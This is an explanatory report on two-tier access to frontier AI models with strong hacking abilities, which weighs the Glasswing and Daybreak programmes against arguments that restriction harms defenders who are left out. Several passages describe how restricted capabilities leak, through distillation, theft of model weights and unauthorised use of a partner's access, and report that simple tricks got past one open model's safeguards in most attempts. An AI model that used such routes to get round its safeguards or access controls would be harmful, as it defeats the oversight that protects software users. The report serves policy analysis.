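# Does restricting access to the most capable AI make ordinary people less safe?

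## What does it mean to restrict access to an AI model, and how did the practice begin?

Restricting access to an AI model means that its developer chooses who may use it, or who may use certain of its abilities, instead of offering the whole model to anyone with an account. Developers usually do this through two-tier access, in which approved users get capabilities that the general public does not. The practice spread in 2026 among developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, mainly because the newest models had become so good at breaking into software that their makers did not want everyone to have them. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, drew worldwide attention to the practice in April 2026, when it withheld a new model from the public and gave it to a group of organisations that maintain widely used software. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT,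 runs a similar scheme.

### A flaw in a phone's browser

Almost every web page sends a phone's browser a small program to run. The browser has to run it quickly while keeping it away from the passwords, photos and messages on the device. The code that does this is enormous and contains mistakes. A mistake that an attacker could use to break in or cause damage is called a vulnerability, and working code or a method that uses one is called an exploit.

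OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a flaw in Chrome, the standard browser on most Android phones. The flaw was in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages. V8 wrongly skipped a safety check when converting certain values into whole numbers, so an undefined value could become a very large number. If the page's program then used that number as a position in a list, V8 could treat the position as inside the list and skip the usual check. The program could then read or overwrite memory used for something else.

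An exploit for this flaw would look like an ordinary link to the phone's owner. Tapping it would load a page whose code writes data where it shouldn't. The attacker would need further vulnerabilities to take over the phone, because Chrome confines the page's code in sandboxes, which are sealed areas meant to contain the damage from such flaws. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, the OpenAI model that found the flaw, also found a way out of the innermost sandbox.

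OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings and reported them privately to Google, which changed the code. Such a change is a patch, and it protects a phone only once the phone has installed it. Someone who keeps dismissing the update notice still carries the old flaw and may be worse off than before, since attackers can compare the old code with the new and see what Google repaired. The case that security teams fear most is the zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers already use when it becomes publicly known, usually before any patch exists. (AI companies often use the word more loosely, for any flaw that the software's own developers did not know about.)

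Attackers and defenders do nearly all of the same work. Both read the code, look for a place where its assumptions fail, and build an exploit to see whether the flaw is real. A defender, meaning anyone who protects systems, from a software maker's security team to a school's only technician, also needs the exploit as proof, because maintainers have little time for bugs that might be harmless. Afterwards, the defender reports the flaw to the software's maintainer, such as Google, while the attacker uses it against a victim. A developer that wants its model to help only defenders therefore learns little from the request itself, since an attacker and a defender may ask in exactly the same words. It can refuse everyone or try to find out who is asking.

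### The range of release choices

The most restrictive option is to keep a model for the developer's own staff. Most frontier models spend some time at this stage while the company tests them or uses them on its own code. The developer can also share a model with a short list of partners it picks, without any open application. A trusted-access programme is open to more people. The developer vets applicants and gives those it accepts a less restricted model. A public model with safeguards is available to anyone, but there are certain things it will not do. Its developer may have trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and may also run a safeguard classifier, a program that checks requests and blocks or redirects those it flags as dangerous. The least restrictive option is an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run.

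Releasing a model's weights openly differs in kind from the other steps. While a model runs on computers that the developer or its business partners control, the developer can tighten a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. Once the weights are published, the developer has no such control over the copies that people already hold.

Some arrangements fall between these choices. In August 2026 Anthropic began to offer its restricted model inside security products, where it works in the background and the customer receives only a finished result, such as a suggested patch or an alert. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can instruct the model directly and steer it towards harm, and that a customer who sees only the patch cannot ask for the exploit.

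AI developers have restricted access to their models since at least 2019. In February of that year, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent text, but published only a small version because it was concerned that people would use the full one to produce misleading text in bulk. It released larger versions over the following months and the complete model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

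### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, that would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software and in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse. The other eleven were seven large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom), two security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

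Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for participants. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of a word). The company also committed $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation to two security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

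The case for withholding Mythos Preview rested on the vulnerabilities it had already found. According to Anthropic, it had found thousands of serious ones within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a component that many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had reached the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to let an attacker go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. The maintainers had patched the flaws in these three examples by the time of the announcement.

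Anthropic expected others to have such abilities before long, possibly including people with no interest in using them safely, and it presented Glasswing as a way to use the time until then. This head start is the time between chosen defenders getting a capability and attackers getting a comparable one.

Those examples came from the company, which had picked them itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model, and its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, where a model must break into a target to retrieve a hidden piece of text, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025.

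The other test was closer to a real attack. The institute built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimated that human experts would need 20 hours to do so. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all attempts. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

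The jump was real, but the test had limits. The simulated network had no security staff defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control environment.

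### One model under two names

Glasswing expanded first, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries at the start of June. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

Then, on 9 June, Anthropic put the same class of model on public sale. It released Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, and stated that they were the same underlying model. The two products differ in their safeguards. When classifiers detect that a Fable 5 user is asking about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or appears to be trying to copy the model's abilities into a rival system, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

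This changed restriction from withholding the model from the public, as in April, to blocking some of its uses. The public had access from June, apart from an interruption of some weeks when the US government stepped in. Anthropic said that the safeguards intervened in under 5% of sessions, and that it had set them cautiously enough to catch some harmless requests. But we can learn little from a figure for all sessions about the people who matter most here. Someone who plans holidays with Fable 5 may never trigger the safeguards, while a technician checking a hospital's software could trigger them all day.

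### OpenAI's course

OpenAI had opened its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, before Glasswing existed. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* dates the launch to February 2026. In April the company added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its then current model that helped more readily with security work. At the end of that month it began supplying a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to what it called critical cyber defenders (Çelebi, 2026). By June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a strategy that the leading developers were converging on.

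In August OpenAI sorted its approved users into two groups under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue users get the general-purpose model without the filters that screen the public's security requests, while Daybreak Red users get models trained specially for security research. OpenAI's approach differs from Anthropic's in that much of the caution is built into the general model and remains when the filters are removed. On OpenAI's own set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login, the public version of GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, the Daybreak Blue version 2.0%, and GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, the Daybreak Red model, 95.0%. Anyone who needs a working exploit therefore needs Red, since Blue is meant for other work, such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software.

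GPT‑6 Astra followed on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability on its internal scale. This means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. Five months earlier, the AI Security Institute had been unable to say whether Mythos Preview could do this. OpenAI still sold Astra to the public, with stronger safeguards, but kept the full security capabilities for a small group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), that group included the US government and companies in the trusted-access programme, but OpenAI declined to give the magazine the organisations' names.

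### Who could use what in December 2026

Both companies have since updated both tiers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the latest Mythos and Fable again share one underlying model. OpenAI's restricted model is GPT‑6 Cyber, released on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reported that it went first to a selected group of Daybreak Red customers, with the rest to follow. Its public counterpart is GPT‑6.2 Astra, which *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists as available to several classes of paying customer. Astra came with stricter security safeguards, which OpenAI says may hinder some vulnerability research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

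| Model | Who can use it | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security professionals and life scientists | Fewer safeguards, depending on the user's approved tier |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The general public | Same underlying model; safeguards block or limit risky areas |
| GPT‑6 Cyber | Approved Daybreak Red customers, a selected group first | Trained for security research and exploit development |
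| GPT‑6.2 Astra | Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers; developers | General-purpose model with stricter security safeguards |

Far more people count as "vetted" than in April. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised on 6 October, has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2. Independent researchers, volunteer maintainers of open-source software and people who hunt bugs for rewards can apply for the lowest tier, which covers defensive tasks such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a reported flaw is real. They need a paid subscription and proof of identity. Only organisations can apply for the middle tier, which permits exploit development and authorised break-in tests. The highest tier is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

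Neither company presents the restrictions as having no drawbacks. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would also stop some legitimate work to repair vulnerabilities, as Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI has also written that frontier defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few".

Critics of two-tier access say it leaves the public with weaker defences against attackers who will get the same capability anyway. Supporters say it gives the people who maintain common software time to repair that software before those attackers get the capability, which makes everyone who uses it safer.

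## How could keeping a tool from the public make the public less safe?

Withholding a model that finds vulnerabilities slows some attackers down, but it also leaves flaws in place that a defender would have removed. Critics of two-tier access think the harm can outweigh the benefit for the people left out. For that to happen, four premises have to hold:

1. Attackers get a comparable capability while the restriction is still in force.
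2. The tool gives defenders a real advantage over working without it.
3. The defenders left out could have used the tool if they had had it.
4. The protection that the chosen defenders gain does not reach everyone else.

Suppose a small medical clinic uses Google's web browser and a booking system that a small local firm wrote years ago. Google has early access to a restricted AI model, but the local firm doesn't. Google uses the model to fix flaws in the browser, and the clinic gets the fixes with its next update, so the restriction doesn't make the browser less safe. But if attackers can already search the booking system for flaws with an equally capable model, and the local firm could have searched it first, the restriction leaves patients' records more exposed than release would have. The restriction doesn't have this effect if attackers have nothing comparable yet, or if the firm has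 nobody who could write the fixes.

So the argument is strongest for obscure software in small hands and weakest for the software on everyone's phone. Most people depend on both.

Much also depends on what counts as "comparable". *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of release decisions, treats a substitute as adequate only for a particular task. A thief who wants a list of flaws in a booking system doesn't need a model that can take over a whole network unaided. Attackers may therefore have caught up for one task while still being well behind for another.

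### The case against restriction

Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tested AI models' hacking abilities and has since co-founded a security company, has made the fullest case against restriction. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models...* (2026), he starts from the capability attackers already have. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, and an attacker can strip out their safety training and retrain them for hacking.

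Saxe also thinks that attackers have good reason to avoid closed models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that until mid-2026, attackers who wanted to use a frontier model had to keep opening fake accounts, and the provider logged everything, so investigators could later learn their methods and targets. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, can run on eight high-end chips in a private warehouse, where no provider monitors its use. On this view, restricting Mythos kept defenders from using a tool that attackers would have been foolish to use.

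Saxe expects defenders to gain more from AI than attackers do. There are more defenders, they have more computing power, and they control the software, so they can check it before anyone else sees it. A skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation by older methods, so AI has less to add. Saxe told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that defenders had used AI to fix tens of thousands of vulnerabilities, while attackers still relied mostly on deceiving people and on flaws that were already public. He concluded that it would have been "a net positive to release those models faster".

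That evidence counts against Saxe's own case. If most attackers still get in by tricking an employee, a clinic has so far lost little by not having the best model for finding software flaws. He answers that criminal gangs, like other businesses, adopt new technology at their own pace, and that the calm may not last. He wants defenders to start using these models before most attackers do so in earnest.

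Saxe makes two independent proposals. The first is to offer the strongest closed models widely, with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response to misuse. The second is for American companies to release stronger open-weight models too, because he fears that Chinese models could end up running commands on most Western servers. He concedes that releasing them would give attackers more capability, with no one able to monitor its use. The second proposal also has little to do with whether a technician should be able to use Mythos.

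R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argued in June 2026 that tiered access shuts out every defender the developer did not pick, without stopping attackers from getting capable models. It gives the example of a bank and an attacker who use the same AI system to look for flaws in the bank's software. The bank has the advantage because it can scan its own source code and fix a flaw permanently, while the attacker can only exploit flaws that remain open. R Street adds that "the little guy" tends to lose when someone other than the market decides who gets a tool, because large firms can afford lawyers and lobbyists who help them stay in favour.

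A bank is a convenient example because it has a security department, and one of the largest banks in the world was a launch partner in Project Glasswing. Many of the organisations left out run software that other people wrote, without access to the source code, so they could not fix a flaw even if they found one.

The Stimson Center, a think tank that works on international security, argues in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that restriction works only in the short term and draws money and attention away from longer-term work, such as speeding up patching and strengthening infrastructure. It points out that the US administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the country's civilian cybersecurity agency while it was tightening control over models. The timing doesn't show that one policy caused the other, and a government could both restrict models and fund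 the agency. Stimson also concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind, but it objects to making such restrictions routine.

Some governments share the critics' view of the attackers. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) read a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that the agencies no longer believed anyone could restrict such capabilities to benign users.

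### The case for letting defenders go first

Supporters of restriction mostly agree that the capability will spread, and Anthropic launched Glasswing on that assumption. Its partners maintain a very large share of the systems that attackers can target worldwide, so fixing a flaw in those systems also protects people outside the programme. There is some evidence that early access helps. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without it.

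Giving the model to everyone on the same day might not let defenders win, even though they outnumber attackers, because they have more to do. An attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it, and then wait for people to install it.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, turn this into a game between an attacker and a defender, with an AI developer deciding when each of them gets a new model. Each week either player can attempt one step, and a better model raises the chance that the attempt succeeds. Their estimated success rates imply the following average times for a single flaw:

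| Who has which model | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If attackers and defenders both get the better model, both work faster, but the attacker's lead over the patch roughly doubles, from 1.5 weeks to 3.1. When only the defender has the model, the patch comes out before the exploit. Once the patch is out, users take about nine more weeks to install it, however good the model is, so an exploit that arrives early does damage for longer.

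The full game has the same pattern. When both sides moved together from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 while the defender's losses hardly changed. Giving the defender a head start brought the frequency down to 0.26 and cut the losses by more than a quarter. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start was about 24 weeks. When Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates at random, some head start was still the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of trials, depending on the pair of models.

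The success rates are uncertain because they are guesses by five AI-simulated experts who read benchmark results, and nobody has measured them in the field. The method also assumes that attackers have no other source of the new capability during the head start, which the critics dispute.

R Street's bank and this game both give the two sides the same tool but reach opposite results, mostly because the software differs in age. A company that scans new code before releasing it can remove a flaw while no attacker can reach it, so the bank does have the advantage there. Old code is already running on millions of machines, and every repair has to get all the way to the user, so a head start helps most with old code.

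Landolt and colleagues' game has only one defender, and they leave the differences between defenders for future work, so their result cannot settle what happens to those who don't get the model. But it hints that they may be less safe. If safety depends on the gap between the two sides' models, then a small firm still waiting for access when attackers reach the frontier is at a disadvantage.

### The time a restriction buys

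Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she explains that this buffer has to end because matching any fixed level of performance keeps getting cheaper, even though training the best model in the world costs more every year. A task that needs a world-class computing centre today may need only a good gaming laptop a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land. Breaking into a power grid takes a fixed level of performance, so a policy of permanently denying people that ability would become steadily more intrusive and less effective.

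Toner still favours some delay. Keeping new models private for a while lengthens the buffer. Forecasting a capability earlier does too, because preparation can begin before the model exists. Much of that preparation needs no AI, and her examples include teaching infrastructure operators what to expect and planning for recovery after a large attack. She warns that the buffer may prove too short, or that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

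The AI Security Institute calls much the same thing "preparation time". In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, it estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier.

A head start of many months can still give defenders little protection. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a chosen defender has protection in place before attackers obtain a substitute. If defenders take an average of two years to deploy their protection and attackers take an average of three months to catch up, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time. A longer one barely helps, because attackers will almost certainly have a substitute by the end of the first year.

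Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, support managed access because it gives defenders time to prepare, but they worry that everyone will waste that time. They compare this to China's Covid-19 lockdowns, which held the virus back for two years. Too few elderly people were vaccinated in that time, and reopening brought a wave of deaths. They propose a government-backed effort to decide which defenders need help first, turn models into tools that a water utility can run, and send engineers to install them. In June 2026 they judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for this.

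### Three approaches to differential access

Ee and Kraprayoon were working on the problem before Glasswing. In a 2025 report, they and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, introduced the term "differential access" for managing who gets a capability, and when, so that defenders benefit more than attackers. They proposed three approaches for developers, with stricter ones for more dangerous capabilities.

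Promote Access suits modest capabilities. The developer releases the model openly and may also pay or help particular defenders to adopt it. Manage Access covers mid-range capabilities and some higher-risk ones. The developer vets users and gives them different abilities according to who they are. Deny by Default restricts the most dangerous capabilities, such as a system that would let a small criminal group attack like a state, but the institute's researchers still want a handful of defenders to have them.

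The researchers also base the choice on how safely an organisation could use the model and how much damage would follow if that organisation were attacked. In one of their examples, a developer applies Manage Access to a potentially high-risk system, giving controlled access to security companies, infrastructure operators and software suppliers while restricting small businesses and the general public. Small users face restrictions because they are hard to vet in large numbers, their passwords are easier to steal, and each of them protects few other people.

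The researchers also warned of an offensive overhang, in which attackers have a capability that many defenders are denied. This could happen if a hostile state built its own model or stole one while the developer was still withholding its version. Defenders would then face the attack without the tool or any practice in using it. The researchers added that schools, water utilities and hospitals are already attractive targets with little money for security, and that strict tiers could widen the gap between them and richer organisations.

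They try to resolve this by choosing defenders whose work protects others, and by giving more people access as the worst flaws disappear. The small business in the example goes without the model because its software supplier has it. That is reasonable for a business whose supplier is on the list, but it doesn't cover the clinic with the old booking system.

### An illustrative calculation

A small numerical model helps show how these considerations conflict. All its numbers are invented, so the results illustrate the argument but don't estimate real-world effects.

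Exposure here means the number of unpatched flaws, added up over the months in which attackers can find them. One flaw that stays open for ten months counts as ten flaw-months, as do ten flaws that each stay open for one month. The chosen firms' software starts with 600 flaws and everyone else's with 400. Defenders fix no flaws until they have the tool. After that, the number of unpatched flaws in their software halves every three months, so a flaw then lasts 4.33 months on average (three divided by the natural logarithm of two).

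Under open release, everyone, including attackers, gets the tool on the first day. The exposure is 600 × 4.33 for the chosen firms and 400 × 4.33 for the others. Under restriction, the chosen firms get the tool at once and attackers wait six months. By then the chosen firms' flaws have halved twice, from 600 to 150, so attackers can exploit only the remaining 150.

| Scenario | Chosen firms' software | Everyone else's software | Total |
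|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 2,597 | 1,731 | 4,328 |
| Restriction; others get the tool when attackers do | 649 | 1,731 | 2,380 |
| Restriction; others get it 3 months after attackers | 649 | 2,931 | 3,580 |
| Restriction; others get it at month 6, but a fifth of attack effort has the capability from the first day | 1,039 | 2,211 | 3,250 |
| Open release; others cannot use the tool for the first 6 months | 2,597 | 4,131 | 6,728 |
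| Restriction; others cannot use the tool for the first 6 months | 649 | 1,731 | 2,380 |

When the other firms get the tool at the same time as the attackers, restriction nearly halves total flaw-months. The entire reduction is in the chosen firms' software. The other firms still have 1,731 flaw-months, the same as under open release.

Every further month they wait adds 400. After three months the total is still 17% lower than under open release, but the others' exposure is 69% higher. The total exceeds that under open release only once they wait about 4.9 months longer than the attackers. A government that looked only at the total could therefore call the policy a success for months while the policy harmed everyone outside the programme.

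Early access for some attackers has a similar effect. This is plausible, since Just Security reported that at least one group had got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. If a fifth of attack effort has the capability from the start, restriction still leads to less total harm than open release, and this holds until the share reaches about 45%. But people who rely on software that nobody is repairing are worse off from the first day, because the better-equipped attackers have six months to search it for flaws.

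The last two rows favour restriction. If the others need six months before they can use the tool, perhaps to hire or train staff, open release exposes them to attackers for that whole time. Restriction holds attackers off until the others are ready, which cuts their exposure from 4,131 to 1,731. This works only if they can prepare without the tool. If their six months begin when they receive it, they aren't ready until month 12, and their exposure under restriction is also 4,131.

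So the public as a whole can become safer while those left out become less safe. But the columns describe software, and one person can depend on both kinds. Someone who banks with a chosen firm and sees a doctor at the clinic becomes safer as a bank customer but may become less safe as a patient.

### What the calculation omits

The calculation ignores the fact that some of the software in the "everyone else" column contains components that the chosen organisations repair, such as the Linux kernel. In the case where the others wait three months longer than the attackers, they fare slightly better than under open release if about half of their flaws are in such shared components and they install the repairs promptly. The result in that row of the table therefore depends heavily on the critics' premise that protection does not spread.

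Other omissions may lead the calculation to understate the risk of restricting access. Attackers who find the chosen firms' software harder to break may turn to everyone else's. They can also use published patches to attack people who haven't installed them. The calculation also treats all flaws as equally serious, assumes no new ones appear, counts a flaw as gone once defenders have dealt with it, and leaves out every other use of the model, from medicine to ordinary programming.

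The argument that attackers "will get it anyway" also treats all attackers alike, whereas Commey separates them. The critics are right about state agencies and rich criminal groups, which can steal a model, copy its abilities or use a foreign one. With Commey's illustrative values, such attackers have a 61% chance of a substitute after one year, and shut-out defenders have a 50% chance. Release at the start would therefore have added slightly more to the defenders' capability than to the attackers'. The critics are much less right about small-time attackers, who have almost no way round a restriction and would gain nearly the whole capability at once from a release.

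Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing open weights with safeguards did best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders followed by public release in 31%, lasting control in 18%, and open weights with few restrictions in 7%. These shares mostly reflect the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions. When the ranges were narrowed or widened, the share for lasting control varied between 8% and 32%. Control did best when small-time misuse was severe and well-equipped attackers were slow to catch up. The other three policies all end in open weights, which nobody can recall, so they go further than the monitored public access that Saxe wants for closed models.

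Between them, the two models leave the dispute resting on a handful of quantities, most of which nobody has measured well:

- how long attackers go without a comparable capability, and how many of them have it from the start;
- how quickly the chosen defenders turn what they find into patches that people have installed;
- how long after the attackers everyone else gets the tool;
- how much time those defenders need before they can use it, and whether they can prepare without it;
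- how much of the software they depend on the chosen organisations repair;
- how many small-time attackers would gain the capability only through public release, and how much harm they would do.

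## How long do restrictions keep attackers from the same capability?

The critics' first premise is that attackers get a comparable capability while a restriction is still in force. For the skill that worried Anthropic most in April 2026, building exploits without human help, this took about five months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and by the end of August anyone could download a Chinese model that came close to it. Some attackers may have needed less time, and attackers still don't have a comparable capability for harder tasks.

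### How a restricted capability spreads

A restriction applies only to the company that imposes it, so a rival can still develop the same capability. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute saw unusually large jumps in hacking ability from two models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By late June, OpenAI's restricted model was ahead of Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). OpenAI also vets its users, so its progress didn't give the public this capability, but it shows how quickly a well-funded competitor can catch up. The Chinese company Z.ai trained its GLM-5.3 model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. That kind of training doesn't require access to an American model.

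When a rival publishes its model's weights, everyone gets the capability at once. This route matters most for attackers who could never build or steal a model themselves.

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models made this way without permission only appear to match the original on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied a day later that this was no longer reliably true, citing the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1, an earlier Z.ai model. Restricting access to a model should make it harder to distill, since outsiders can't send it questions. But they can still copy a public model's general programming skill, which is much of what hacking requires.

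Theft is the fastest way for attackers to get the same capability. A model is a set of files, and a thief who copies them gets its full ability without the classifiers the developer runs around it. The thief still needs a data centre's worth of chips to use it. A careful thief would keep the theft secret, so no published estimate of how long attackers take to catch up can account for theft.

The last route is through an approved partner's access, which lets an attacker use the model without having the model's files. Unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview this way on the day it launched. The developer can cut such users off once it notices them. But adding partners to protect more software also adds staff, contractors and accounts through which attackers could get in.

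### How researchers measure the lag

Open weights are the easiest of these routes to measure, because anyone can test a published model. Researchers take an open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that reached the same score, and measure the time between the two models. The result depends on the test, which closed models they include, and the day they stop counting.

AISI based its estimate of four to seven months on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws and breaking codes. The easiest suited a technically minded novice, while eight required ten or more years of experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched a closed model released five months earlier. The second test was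 the 32-step company network that Mythos Preview had completed. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks. Its internal tests of models from the first nine months of 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months, so the lag had shrunk.

AISI also warned that these results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. GLM-5.2 had caught up with February's models, which predate that jump. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

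The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability and has a separate version for cybersecurity. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found that, on the cybersecurity index, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Open-weight models are less far behind on the general index, where Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) found an average gap of four months from January to May 2026.

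Raschka (2026) gives the shortest estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using a different index of general ability. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because a lag counted to the present grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

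Developers can also train for a benchmark whose questions are public, or train on the questions by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds open-weight models four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions.

| Source | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
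| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Index of cybersecurity ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Index of general ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Index of general ability, public closed models only | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks of various abilities | 4 to 6 months (public), 8 to 10 months (private) |

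Raschka's figure is the least useful for judging a restriction because it concerns general ability and counts only closed models that the public can use. Under that method, time is measured from 9 June for Mythos-class models, when Fable 5 went on sale, although the Glasswing partners had already been using Mythos Preview for nine weeks. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

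The two cybersecurity estimates are closer than they look. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count Epoch's six to seven months back from October to March or April, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But GLM-5.3's weights had been public since late August, and counting back from then would make the lag about five months, well inside AISI's range.

### Anthropic's forecast and the arrival of GLM-5.3

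Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). In June Anthropic forecast that rivals would have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, or December at the earliest.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Fable 5. Z.ai considered it capable enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while a few chosen security partners tested it, so some defenders got a head start here too, though a very short one. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change the model.

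Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3 and conceded that the head start was over. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in late September that models comparable to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same tricks never worked on Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a free competitor look dangerous, but not in admitting that others had matched its restricted model well ahead of its forecast.

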